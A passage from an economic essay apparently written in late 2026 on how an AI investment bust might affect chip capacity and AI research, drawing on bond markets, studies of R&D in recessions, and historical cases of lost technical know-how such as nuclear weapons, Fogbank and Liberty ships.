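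CoreWeave's bonds fell further. In spring 2026 the company sold bonds that pay 9.75% a year and fall due in October 2031. By 25 November they traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would earn almost 18% a year by holding the bonds until they fall due, provided CoreWeave makes every payment. Investors demand a return that high only when they doubt they will be repaid in full.

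The German investor page *KI-Schulden* (2026) reports that insurance against a CoreWeave default cost 13.14% of the insured amount per year on the same day, and cites an implied 68% chance of default within five years. If lenders would recover 40% of their money, which is the usual assumption, an insurer breaks even when the yearly risk of default is 13.14 ÷ 0.6, or about 22%. The chance that CoreWeave survives five years is then e^(−0.22 × 5), or about 33%. The true risk is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. The market also has so few buyers and sellers that a handful of trades can move the price. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that bettors on a prediction market put CoreWeave's chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at only 28%. It also reports that the company's interest costs were $846 million in the third quarter, against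 operating income of $207 million.

Lenders still trust the richest companies. CNA cites a Reuters analysis of how much more interest investors demand from AI companies than from very safe borrowers. Over three months this premium rose by a median of 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, 1.78 for Oracle and 1.18 for data centre projects. For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft it rose by only 0.15. On $10 billion of debt, those increases would add $15 million a year to Microsoft's interest bill and $557 million to CoreWeave's.

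Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers in early November, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026). A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. One company could cut while total spending still grew, so these answers are not a forecast of a bust. Only 3% predicted a recession.

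The companies had not changed their plans by early December. The Business Times expects the four largest to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that Oracle's revenue from renting out computing grew 121% in a year, and that customers whose contracts had run out paid 20% more to renew. CoreWeave's revenue grew 168%, and its chief executive said it was "largely sold out through 2027". Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering ever. Its shares briefly fell below the offer price, but by 3 December they were 45% above it.

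Sellers have an incentive to say they are sold out, but they would struggle to charge more for renewals if customers had other choices. Orders for later years are weaker evidence. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and one contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion.

### The sceptics' case

Ed Zitron, a writer on the technology business, argues that AI companies sell their product for less than it costs to make. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to run for one more user, but every question to a chatbot uses computing power, so losses grow along with sales. Other businesses rely on these low prices for their own products and would lose customers if prices rose to cover costs. In November 2025 he published leaked Microsoft figures showing that OpenAI had spent more on running its models than it earned in the first half of that year, according to Hindustan Times'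 *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the technology itself will disappoint. He argues that language models reproduce patterns in text without a reliable model of the world, and that making them larger doesn't stop them from inventing facts, so companies can't trust them with important work. He also argues that no developer can charge high prices for long, because they all use much the same methods.

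Zitron's point about costs was good for early 2025, and OpenAI was still making steep losses in late 2026, which supports him. But Anthropic has reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Mills warns that this figure excluded the cost of paying staff in shares, and that the quarter came before most of the company's largest computing contracts. Marcus is probably right that competition will keep prices down, but the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since 2024 is hard to explain if businesses can't use their products.

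If competition keeps profits low while the models continue to improve, investors could lose heavily even though customers would still want more computing. A crash would do more lasting damage if customers decided the models were not worth running.

### From a crash to fewer chips

Chips can keep running after share prices fall. The fall affects the capacity to build AI through a series of later decisions, starting with lenders' decisions to charge more or refuse to lend.

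Companies then cancel construction projects, mostly ones they have barely started. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and a crash cuts its expected value to $6 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion should stop, because it would have to spend $9 billion more for something worth $6 billion. A company that has spent $7 billion should finish, because it only has to spend $3 billion more. This is another reason data centres would keep opening for a while after a crash.

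Companies order fewer chips when they have fewer sites to put them in. Orders showed no sign of falling in November, when Nvidia reported another quarter of sales above expectations. Orders can also fall for non-financial reasons, because chips need a building and power. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centres, counts about $200 billion of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026.

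The shortage would mostly affect developers' research. If a company splits 100 units of computing power equally between paying customers and research, then loses 20, it will probably take the whole loss from research. That would cut research from 50 units to 30, or by 40%. Some researchers would also leave, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, which would have lost value.

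A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's essay about a possible crash in AI shares argued that AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment. In the reader's view, progress comes from exponential growth in computing power and better algorithms, which depend on exponential growth in money and people, and a crash would interrupt that growth. By contrast, the reader said, less money would hardly have slowed the iPhone's development, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

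Todd agreed that a large, lasting fall in investment would slow AI a great deal. But he said share prices can crash without such a fall, because the big cloud companies have other businesses that earn money in good times and bad. He admitted that this argument was more convincing when he wrote the essay, before those companies borrowed so much. He also said companies have already paid for much of the next few years' growth, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances could bring investors back in that time. The reader accepted this point and no longer thought it likely that falling investment and slowing progress would make each other worse.

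Charles Jones's growth theory supports the reader's basic point, because it implies that algorithms improve more slowly once research effort stops growing. Todd is probably right about the delay. Railway construction was similarly delayed, peaking two years after share prices.

Buying AI chips cheaply after a crash would keep them running but wouldn't add any. A common reply to worries about a crash is that rich companies or governments would step in this way, as buyers did after earlier busts. Investors who bought bankrupt telecoms networks for a fraction of their cost made large profits. But such purchases can even discourage building, because an owner who paid 30 cents on the dollar can rent out computing power at prices that no new data centre could match. For capacity to keep growing, someone would have to order new chips while cheap old ones were plentiful. Microsoft and Google could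 afford to, and a government might for military reasons.

### What would remain after five years

Rails and fibre stay useful for decades. The Business Times estimates that an AI chip may cover its costs for only two to five years. If that is right, a long AI bust would leave far less useful infrastructure behind than the Railway Mania did.

Rental prices in 2026 suggest that AI chips have a longer useful life. Thoelcke reports that rental prices for CoreWeave's older chips, from the A100 and H100 generations, rose 30–50% in a single quarter. The television host Jim Cramer, relaying a conversation with CoreWeave's chief executive, said the company would earn more from its four-year-old chips in 2027 than in any year so far.

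This evidence comes from a shortage, though, which a bust would end. By Zeoli's figures, the rent of an A100 chip would have to fall by 60–75% from its 2026 level before owners would save money by switching the chips off. Even then, they could turn the chips back on when demand returned.

The table shows how many chips would be in service five years after a bust, as a percentage of the number at the start, assuming purchases had been growing by 50% a year until then.

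| Working life of a chip | Purchases stop | Purchases fall by three quarters | Purchases fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0% | 42% | 83% |
| 6 years | 37% | 82% | 128% |
| 8 years | 73% | 117% | 160% |

After their booms, railway building fell by about three quarters and telecoms investment fell by half. A bust of the same depth in AI investment could reduce the number of AI chips, especially if they last only four years. Buildings, power lines and grid connections would last much longer, and a later owner could fill the buildings with new chips.

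Total computing power would hold up better than the number of chips, because newer chips do more. Suppose companies' yearly purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. The companies then cut spending on chips by three quarters and keep it there, while the computing power each dollar buys keeps rising by 30% a year. If chips last six years, total computing power would still grow by about 19% in the first year after the cut and would be 2.4 times as large after five years. If chips last four years, it would shrink by about 12% in the fourth year, when the last chips bought during the boom are retired, but would still be 1.6 times its original size after five years.

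On these numbers, if AI investment crashed as deeply as railway investment did, the computing power available for AI would grow much more slowly and might briefly shrink. This result depends heavily on chips continuing to improve, and such a deep cut in chipmakers' sales would slow that improvement.

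## What recessions do to research

A crash in AI investment could come alone or together with a general recession. Either would affect chip purchases and research, including the research that makes each generation of chips better than the last. Economists have two opposing theories about how downturns affect research, which they test mostly on companies' spending on research and development (R&D).

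According to one theory, companies should do more research in recessions because it costs them less. The idea goes back to the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought recessions could be useful. When a company moves an engineer from production to research, it loses whatever the engineer would have produced. Suppose that is $200,000 worth of goods a year in a boom but only $150,000 in a recession, when customers buy less. The engineer makes as many discoveries either way, so the research costs the company a quarter less in the recession.

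The other theory is that companies run short of cash. Research may take years to pay off, and lenders are wary of it because they can't seize and sell a half-finished idea if the borrower goes bankrupt. Companies therefore pay for much of it out of profits, which fall in a recession, just when research is cheapest.

In practice, R&D usually falls during recessions. Peters, Hud and colleagues list eight studies of business R&D that broadly agree on this. That counts against the first theory, but it doesn't prove the second, because companies with plenty of cash cut R&D too.

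### Why companies with cash also cut back

*On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Barlevy, 2004) compares the growth of American R&D with the growth of the economy up to 2002. R&D growth dropped in nearly every recession year before 1980, but the link was looser after that. In the 1991 recession, growth in the number of researchers fell, but growth in spending fell only after the recession ended. Because these are growth rates, a drop often meant that research grew more slowly, not that it shrank.

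He then looks only at listed companies with at least $50 million of cash flow in 1996 dollars, roughly the top fifth. Their research followed the economy more closely than research at listed companies in general, and its growth fell in every recession. He found much the same for companies with a high net worth. If a shortage of cash were the whole explanation, research at these companies should have held up or even increased. A shortage of cash also wouldn't explain why companies tend to retrain staff and upgrade machines when business is slow, since these can cost as much as research. The cash-flow test isn't conclusive, because a company with plenty of cash may still hoard it when it doesn't know how long a recession will last.

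Barlevy's own explanation is that inventors don't keep the profits from an idea for long, because rivals build on it and overtake them. Suppose a new product earns $10 million a year in normal times and $4 million a year in a two-year recession. The research behind it costs $5 million in normal times and $4 million in the recession.

| Time until rivals overtake the product | Earnings per dollar of research, launched at the start of the recession | Earnings per dollar of research, launched in normal times |
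|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2 | $4 |
| 20 years | $47 | $40 |

A company that expects to lose its lead within two years should put off research until times are better, while one that expects to keep its lead for twenty years should do the research during the recession, when it is cheap. Society as a whole is closer to the second case, because rivals build on the original idea and people continue to benefit from it. So companies do too much of their research in booms and too little in recessions. Barlevy repeats this conclusion in the published version, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007).

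This bad timing does little harm in Barlevy's model. Economic fluctuations cost people about 0.36% of their lifetime consumption, which is three times the usual estimate but still small. Research falls in the model's recessions only if companies' fixed costs exceed about 8.6% of output. Barlevy sets them at 8.8%, just above that threshold, but data on office and supervisory staff suggest the true figure is about 13%.

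If he is right, research should fall most in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents offer little protection. Fabrizio and Tsolmon found this pattern in 2014, according to Sedgley, Burger and Tan, though van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) have doubts about the model they used.

### Level losses and growth losses

In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) tested the textbook view that output returns to its old trend after a recession. They estimated how output develops in the years after a crisis in a large set of rich, developing and formerly communist countries. Countries recovered part of the output they lost in civil wars, but output did not rebound significantly after financial crises.

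*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) estimates a lasting loss of 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency, and 10% after a banking crisis. It also finds permanent losses, on average, after all types of recession in data from 1974 to 2012.

These are level losses, not growth losses, if growth then returns to its old rate. Suppose an economy of size 100 has been growing by 3% a year. A crisis either destroys 10% of output once, or reduces growth to 2% a year for good:

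| Years after the crisis | No crisis | Level loss | Growth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 116 | 104 | 110 |
| 20 | 181 | 163 | 149 |
| 50 | 438 | 395 | 269 |

The level loss looks worse at first, but after about eleven years the growth loss has cost more, and the gap keeps widening.

The faster something grows, the less a one-time loss matters. An economy growing 3% a year needs about three and a half years to make up a 10% loss. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would make up a 10% loss in about a month and a 50% loss in about seven months. But if growth fell permanently from 3.3-fold to twofold a year, capacity after five years would be only a twelfth of what it would otherwise have been.

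Some of the measured losses may not be real. Cerra and Saxena found that growth expectations were too optimistic before financial crises, so the old trend may have been partly a boom that couldn't last. Output can also stay low because people are out of work or companies have bought fewer machines, even if no knowledge has been lost.

*Medium-Term Business Cycles* (Comin and Gertler, 2006) connects these losses to research. Since the Second World War, many rich countries have gone through long periods of strong growth and long periods of stagnation. Economists usually count these slow swings as part of the trend, but Comin and Gertler count them as part of the business cycle. An earlier version of the paper reported that the stagnant periods often came with serious recessions, while the strong ones had mild recessions or none. In Comin and Gertler's model, a shock unrelated to technology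 reduces R&D, and productivity is lower for years afterward.

The study's main weakness is its small number of cases. Barlevy notes that it covers swings lasting 8 to 50 years, and the postwar record is long enough to include only one or two of the longest.

### Slower adoption after 2008

A new technology raises productivity only when companies start using it. *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2019) examines how quickly companies took up 26 technologies, from tufted carpets to CT scanners, between 1947 and 2003. The data cover 21 of the technologies in Britain and five in the United States. For each technology, the paper measures the yearly growth in the ratio of companies that had adopted it to companies that hadn't. When income per person was 1% below trend, this growth was about 3.7 percentage points lower.

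If 20% of companies use a technology and the ratio of users to non-users grows at its normal rate of about 30% a year, 35% of companies will use it after three years. If income per person stays 3% below trend, the ratio will grow by about 19% a year, and only 30% of companies will use the technology after three years. The 2008 recession had a larger effect in Britain, where three internet technologies, including broadband, spread 74% more slowly in 2009 than their average pace.

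Anzoategui and colleagues built a model of the American economy in which companies choose how much to spend on R&D and on adopting new technology. Between 2005 and 2015, productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment, fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its trend. In the model, companies' R&D and adoption account for about 6 of those points. The decline before 2008 came mostly from research becoming less productive, and the decline afterwards came mostly from slower adoption.

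The timing makes this hard to prove. Productivity began to slip around 2004, well before the crisis, and other economists think the slowdown was bad luck. The United States also has no overall measure of technology adoption, so Anzoategui and colleagues had to infer it with their model. As a check, they compared the model with their data on the 26 technologies, and adoption responds to the economy only about half as strongly in the model as in the data. The gap is within the margin of error, and if anything it suggests that the model understates the effect.

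If the model is right, much of the loss was recoverable. Inventors kept producing new technologies after 2008, and the stock of technologies that companies had not yet adopted reached its highest level in the period studied. Companies could catch up quickly if demand recovered, but a long stagnation would keep adoption slow. The recession of 1981–82, by contrast, had no lasting effect on productivity. Lower interest rates and government spending helped output recover quickly.

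### Young companies and their investors

Companies cut research much more after the dot-com crash than in the recession of 2008. Anzoategui and colleagues found that 19 of 29 industries with large R&D budgets spent less on R&D in 2002 than at their peak around 2000. This spending fell by about a fifth in both computers and software.

The cuts came mostly from young companies. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) covers six American industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. By 2000, companies that had gone public since 1970 did more than half of the R&D in five of the six. These newcomers had little profit to reinvest and lacked the collateral lenders wanted, so they paid for research by selling more shares. The most successful ones had each raised about $20 million from venture capitalists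 and more than $1 billion on the stock market.

When investors stopped buying new shares after 2000, R&D fell sharply at young high-tech companies but hardly changed at older ones. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) found that both cash flow and share sales affected R&D at the young companies but not at the mature ones. The effect was large enough for the supply of finance to explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s.

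But promising research may have caused some of the share sales, since companies also sell shares to pay for such research. Brown and Petersen's statistical controls for demand reduce this problem but don't remove it. Better evidence is that older companies had no similar boom and bust, even though they sold to many of the same customers.

Booms also affect which start-ups get money. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. About 27% had gone bankrupt by the end of 2010. Start-ups first funded when many others were getting money failed more often. But those that succeeded were worth more when they went public, and they produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

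More failures together with bigger successes in booms suggest that investors were taking riskier bets. If they had only lowered their standards, the successes should have been smaller. One such bet was Sequoia Capital's $12.5 million investment in Google in 1999, when other search engines already dominated the market. Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion by 2005.

Booms may happen because there are more exciting ideas around. To separate the effect of money from that of ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised more than a year earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds and other large investors often decide on buyout and venture funds together. When they put more into both, start-ups get more money for reasons unrelated to their ideas. The pattern remained, but the method fails if general optimism both attracts money to buyout funds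 and makes venture capitalists bolder a year or two later.

*Financial Distancing* (2020), by Sabrina Howell, Josh Lerner, Ramana Nanda and Richard Townsend, examines American patents from 1976 to 2017. It finds that the patents venture-backed companies applied for during recessions were cited less often and drew less on basic science. Early-stage funding is especially sensitive to downturns. It fell by 38% in the first two months of the Covid pandemic in the United States, while funding for more mature start-ups barely changed. The patent data cover only five recessions, though, and citations are a rough measure of an idea's value.

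### The 1930s

The Great Depression was far deeper than any of these recessions, yet it was a good time for American technology. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field calculated that productivity grew about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with about 2% in the 1920s and 1.9% in the long boom after the Second World War. He attributes much of this growth to new roads, which made trucking and distribution more efficient, and to company laboratories. Manufacturers employed about 11,000 people in research in 1933 and nearly 28,000 in 1940.

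Field's choice of years matters because productivity usually rises and falls with the economy. He ends in 1941 because the economy was close to full strength by then, but factories were also producing for the war. His result also doesn't show that the Depression caused the progress. Companies had been setting up laboratories since before 1929, and they might have hired more researchers in a healthy economy.

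In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2023), Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti compared American regions that the Depression hit hard with regions it hit less. Independent inventors, who had often relied on local banks and wealthy neighbours for money, patented much less in the hard-hit regions, and the drop lasted for many years. Large companies in those regions patented more, especially through young inventors who might otherwise have worked alone.

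Most of the lost independent patents were of low quality, so the damage to technology was smaller than the drop in numbers suggests. But comparing regions can't measure the Depression's effect on the whole country, because a national loss of money or confidence would have affected every region.

### How much of this applies to AI

The finding about young companies applies most directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors much as the newcomers of the 1990s did. Google and Meta resemble the older companies whose research hardly changed. Hall and Lerner similarly conclude in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, a survey of the evidence, that small, new companies clearly have trouble paying for research, while the evidence for large ones is mixed. But Google and Meta now borrow for their data centres as well, so their AI research may be less secure than an older company's R&D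 was in 2001.

Barlevy's argument fits AI too, because a leading model may keep its lead for only a few months. If customers cut spending, developers would have good reason to favour research that pays off quickly. But the argument fits less well while a developer is losing money and relies on investors who expect profits in the distant future. The developer's research then depends on what those investors believe, which can change faster than sales.

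The argument that research is cheaper in recessions is weaker for AI, which needs expensive chips as well as people. Barlevy discusses a theory that research falls in recessions because it uses goods, such as laboratory equipment, rather than workers with little else to do. He rejects this theory for ordinary R&D, where wages are the main cost. It is much more plausible for AI, because a developer that needs new chips must find the cash for them even when its engineers have little else to do.

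Running a chip that a company already owns, however, costs much less than the chip usually rents for, so if customers disappeared, the owner could use it for research at little cost. A fall in demand for AI could therefore leave developers with more computing power for experiments, as Schumpeter's argument implies, provided they could still pay their staff and electricity bills. A fall in lending would not free any chips if customers kept buying.

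Averages over thousands of start-ups are a poor guide to leading AI research, because a few companies pay for most of it. One chief executive's decision to keep funding that work through a recession could matter more than the average. The start-up studies are more useful for the rest of the field. If a crash makes venture capitalists cautious, it could cut off funding for small companies that are trying alternatives to large language models, even while the big developers carry on.

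The 1930s show that a young research industry can grow through a severe recession. That is some reason to think AI research could survive a recession that starts elsewhere in the economy. It is much weaker evidence that AI research could survive a bust in AI itself, because companies in the 1930s had not lost faith in their laboratories.

The national output figures are a poor guide to how deep an AI bust would be, since AI developers can lose far more than 10% of their funding. After a crash, it could also be hard to tell whether the crash had slowed the growth of AI spending or only lowered its level, because that growth has to slow eventually even without a crash.

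## Technologies that were lost and had to be relearned

After a bust or a recession, researchers can usually pick up where they left off because the knowledge they need still exists. But MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that humanity could lose some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, and so partly "uninvent" them, if it stopped designing them for long enough.

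### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

The two sociologists think that building a weapon takes tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, as well as the physics, which would survive in libraries everywhere. If the last experienced designers died without training successors, later builders would have to repeat much of the original effort, even with the old documents. In the version of the argument in his book *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough for this to happen.

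Part of the evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the work needed to build the first atomic bomb. They understood the idea well by early 1943, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

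Copying the bomb was slow too. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. These delays show only roughly how much tacit knowledge mattered, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

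MacKenzie and his co-author also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers used programs of up to a million lines of code but insisted that the programs couldn't replace judgement. They considered a prediction of a weapon's power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured value.

MacKenzie gives three reasons not to take the argument too far. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know from the start that it can work. Some of the necessary skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and other industries. And a crude weapon might take much less skill than the ones governments have built.

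People who stop testing their work can lose touch with reality without noticing. In 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years. Designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially after some senior colleagues left. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

American nuclear testing stopped again in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to train young scientists on simulated tests, at a time when even a new epoxy in an old weapon could alarm the design team. MacKenzie expected the warhead Britain was bringing into service in the mid-1990s to be the country's last for at least a generation. Britain announced a replacement in 2020, about 25 years later. The United States is also developing a new warhead, and its laboratory directors have vouched for the existing ones every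 year without nuclear tests.

The loss that MacKenzie feared has not visibly happened, though only a nuclear test could show whether the new designers are as good as the old. The United States has spent billions of dollars a year on simulation, experiments and training to prevent that loss. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of lasting disarmament, along with changes to materials, institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

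### How fast factories forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories, where they can compare costs before and after a slowdown. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship of which American yards built about 2,700 during the Second World War. The hours of labour per ship fell steeply as yards gained experience. To allow for forgetting, economists treat experience as a stock that depreciates at a monthly rate δ (delta):

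*experience this month = (1 − δ) × experience last month + ships built last month*

Researchers can't directly observe δ, the rate at which a yard loses its experience, so they try different values and keep the one that best predicts the labour each yard used. If a yard builds ships more slowly for several months and then needs more hours of labour per ship, the best value is above zero.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that the shipyards forgot 15–25% a month. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, and found much less forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, quotes César Hidalgo, who studies economic complexity, as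 putting Thompson's estimate at 3–6% a month.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed made from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. Production dropped from about 40 planes in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978, and each plane then took more labour to build. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its production experience each month.

The last column of the table assumes that labour falls by 20% each time experience doubles, a common rate in manufacturing.

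| Estimate | Experience lost per month | Left after a year without production | Extra labour on the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15–25% | 3–14% | 90–200% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 0–6% | 48–100% | 0–27% |
| L-1011, Benkard | about 4% | 61% | 17% |

The method has a serious weakness because a slowdown also disrupts a factory in other ways. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* discusses the work of Gerald Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner for its manufacturer. They ask whether workers forget when production slows or whether something else raises costs. For example, if a company lays off its newest staff, the remaining workers may have to move to jobs they haven't done before, which would look like forgetting in the data even if nobody had forgotten anything.

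Economists may also have overestimated how much the yards learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) shows that at one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with the amount of equipment. Quality also fell, with more ships at risk of cracking badly enough to endanger their crews.

Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) tracked defects at a car plant and found that most of what people learned became part of the plant's equipment and organisation rather than staying with individual workers. A company like that can lose staff without losing much skill, but would lose a lot of it if the company broke up.

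On this evidence, an estimated loss of 15–25% a month is too high. A loss of a few per cent a month is plausible for complex products, and the true figure could be lower. All of these estimates concern cost. Lockheed needed more hours to build an L-1011 after the slowdown, but it never lost the ability to build one.

### A warhead material and two reactors

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead on American submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the plant in the 1990s. In 2000, the government wanted to refurbish the warhead and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the makers had kept few records, almost all of the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

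The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), saw the danger early. It planned to practise in the pilot plant, build a new factory in time for two years of trial production, and develop a substitute material as a backup. But it stopped paying for the pilot plant in 2003 and resumed only when the new factory was running late. The factory, the first built on the site in 30 years, opened about a year behind schedule, which halved the time for trials. The NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008.

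According to an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's journal, the original makers of Fogbank had unknowingly depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern equipment removed the impurity, and the new Fogbank didn't work properly until staff found out why. Losing the original experts to retirement didn't cause this problem, because they had never known the impurity mattered and so could not have told anyone.

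People still disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, thinks poor planning and incompetent management were at least as much to blame. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the NNSA only had to make the work a priority. The delays at the factory support both views. But the NNSA had expected to need two years of practice to make something it had made before, and in a review of another warhead programme it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In a reply on the Center's website, the agency says that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

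The United States also lost much of its ability to build nuclear reactors. Two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia were the first in more than thirty years that an American utility had started from scratch and finished. They were expected to cost about $14 billion and be running by 2017, but they cost more than $30 billion, and the second didn't start commercial operation until April 2024. Many American suppliers had left the business, and few managers had ever built a reactor. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. A similar project in South Carolina stopped in 2017 after its owners had spent about $9 billion.

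China had been building reactors steadily, yet its first reactor of the same design, at Sanmen, took just over nine years, from 2009 to 2018, compared with a little over ten for the first at Vogtle. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when work began, which hurt builders in both countries. Much of the delay at Vogtle therefore came from building a new design, and less from lost skills. The extra cost is harder to attribute because wages and regulation also differ.

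The builders at Vogtle did relearn how to build reactors, and their second reportedly cost about a fifth less than their first. But no other American utility was ready to start a reactor when they finished, and many of the workers who had learned the job moved on.

### Fewer people, simpler tools?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a smaller population could lose skills even if it kept practising them, and that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived it had perhaps 4,000 people. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate a lot of fish. Their descendants did neither, and had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded.

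In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher, through luck or a helpful mistake. The average skill changes in each generation by

*change in skill* = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the best teacher (more for harder skills), and β is how much learners vary. A large population is more likely to include someone who improves on the best teacher, and everyone in the next generation can then copy that person. Skill holds steady at an N of about 620 if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. A population below the threshold keeps trying but gets worse at the skill each generation, until it settles for something simpler.

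Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected this account in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*. They point out that children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn mainly from their parents or other relatives, and if so, population size matters much less. They also find little support for it in the archaeological record or in studies of recent hunter-gatherers, whose tools often seem to depend more on the risks of their environment. Tasmanians may have stopped needing some of their tools.

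Under the right conditions, larger groups can be better at preserving complex skills. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. But the players could all watch one another, and Vaesen and colleagues doubt that people in real societies can do the same.

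Tasmania is weak evidence about modern technology, since writing and formal teaching make it much easier to copy a skill accurately. But in Henrich's model, keeping a skill depends on how many people can learn from its best practitioners, and for some steps in making AI chips that may be a few hundred people in one company.

### Copies and know-how in AI

Copies protect the written part of AI knowledge. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, takes up about 700 gigabytes, so it fits on one hard drive. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If every leading developer shut down and deleted its files, people would lose only a little of what the best models can do.

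Open weights also preserve some of the capacity to build AI. Engineers can adapt a published model to new tasks, or use it to write code or produce training data for another model, without repeating the expensive original training run. But they can't use it to make chips, and they learn little from it about managing a much larger run.

Some of the knowledge needed to train a large model is tacit. A paper can list the final settings, but people learn when to intervene mostly by watching runs go wrong. In 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a replication of OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the team's logbook. Over two months, engineers manually restarted the training at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 faulty machines. When the model began to get worse, they went back to an earlier save and resumed training with a lower learning rate.

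Developers have still copied AI advances much faster than countries copied the atomic bomb. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, although OpenAI had not published its method. A dozen or so organisations in several countries have trained very large models, and staff often move from one organisation to another. If one went bankrupt, its team would break up, but others would still know how to train such models.

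The craft would fade everywhere only if nearly all of these organisations stopped for years. If they did, and know-how declined at Benkard's rate of about 4% a month, about 8% would be left after five years. On the learning curve in the table, the next large run would then take a bit more than twice the labour. That would be a serious setback, but the ability would not be lost. Engineers might also leave out something that nobody had realised was important, such as a filter on the training data, as happened with the impurity in Fogbank. They would probably find the problem sooner than the NNSA did, because they can test many ideas cheaply on small models.

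### Taiwan and Veldhoven

Chip making is easier to lose, because it depends on factories as well as skill and few companies can do it. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. They also estimated that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year, electronics companies would lose about $490 billion in sales, and that building replacement factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Both dollar figures cover all kinds of chips, and they are probably too low now because they predate the AI boom.

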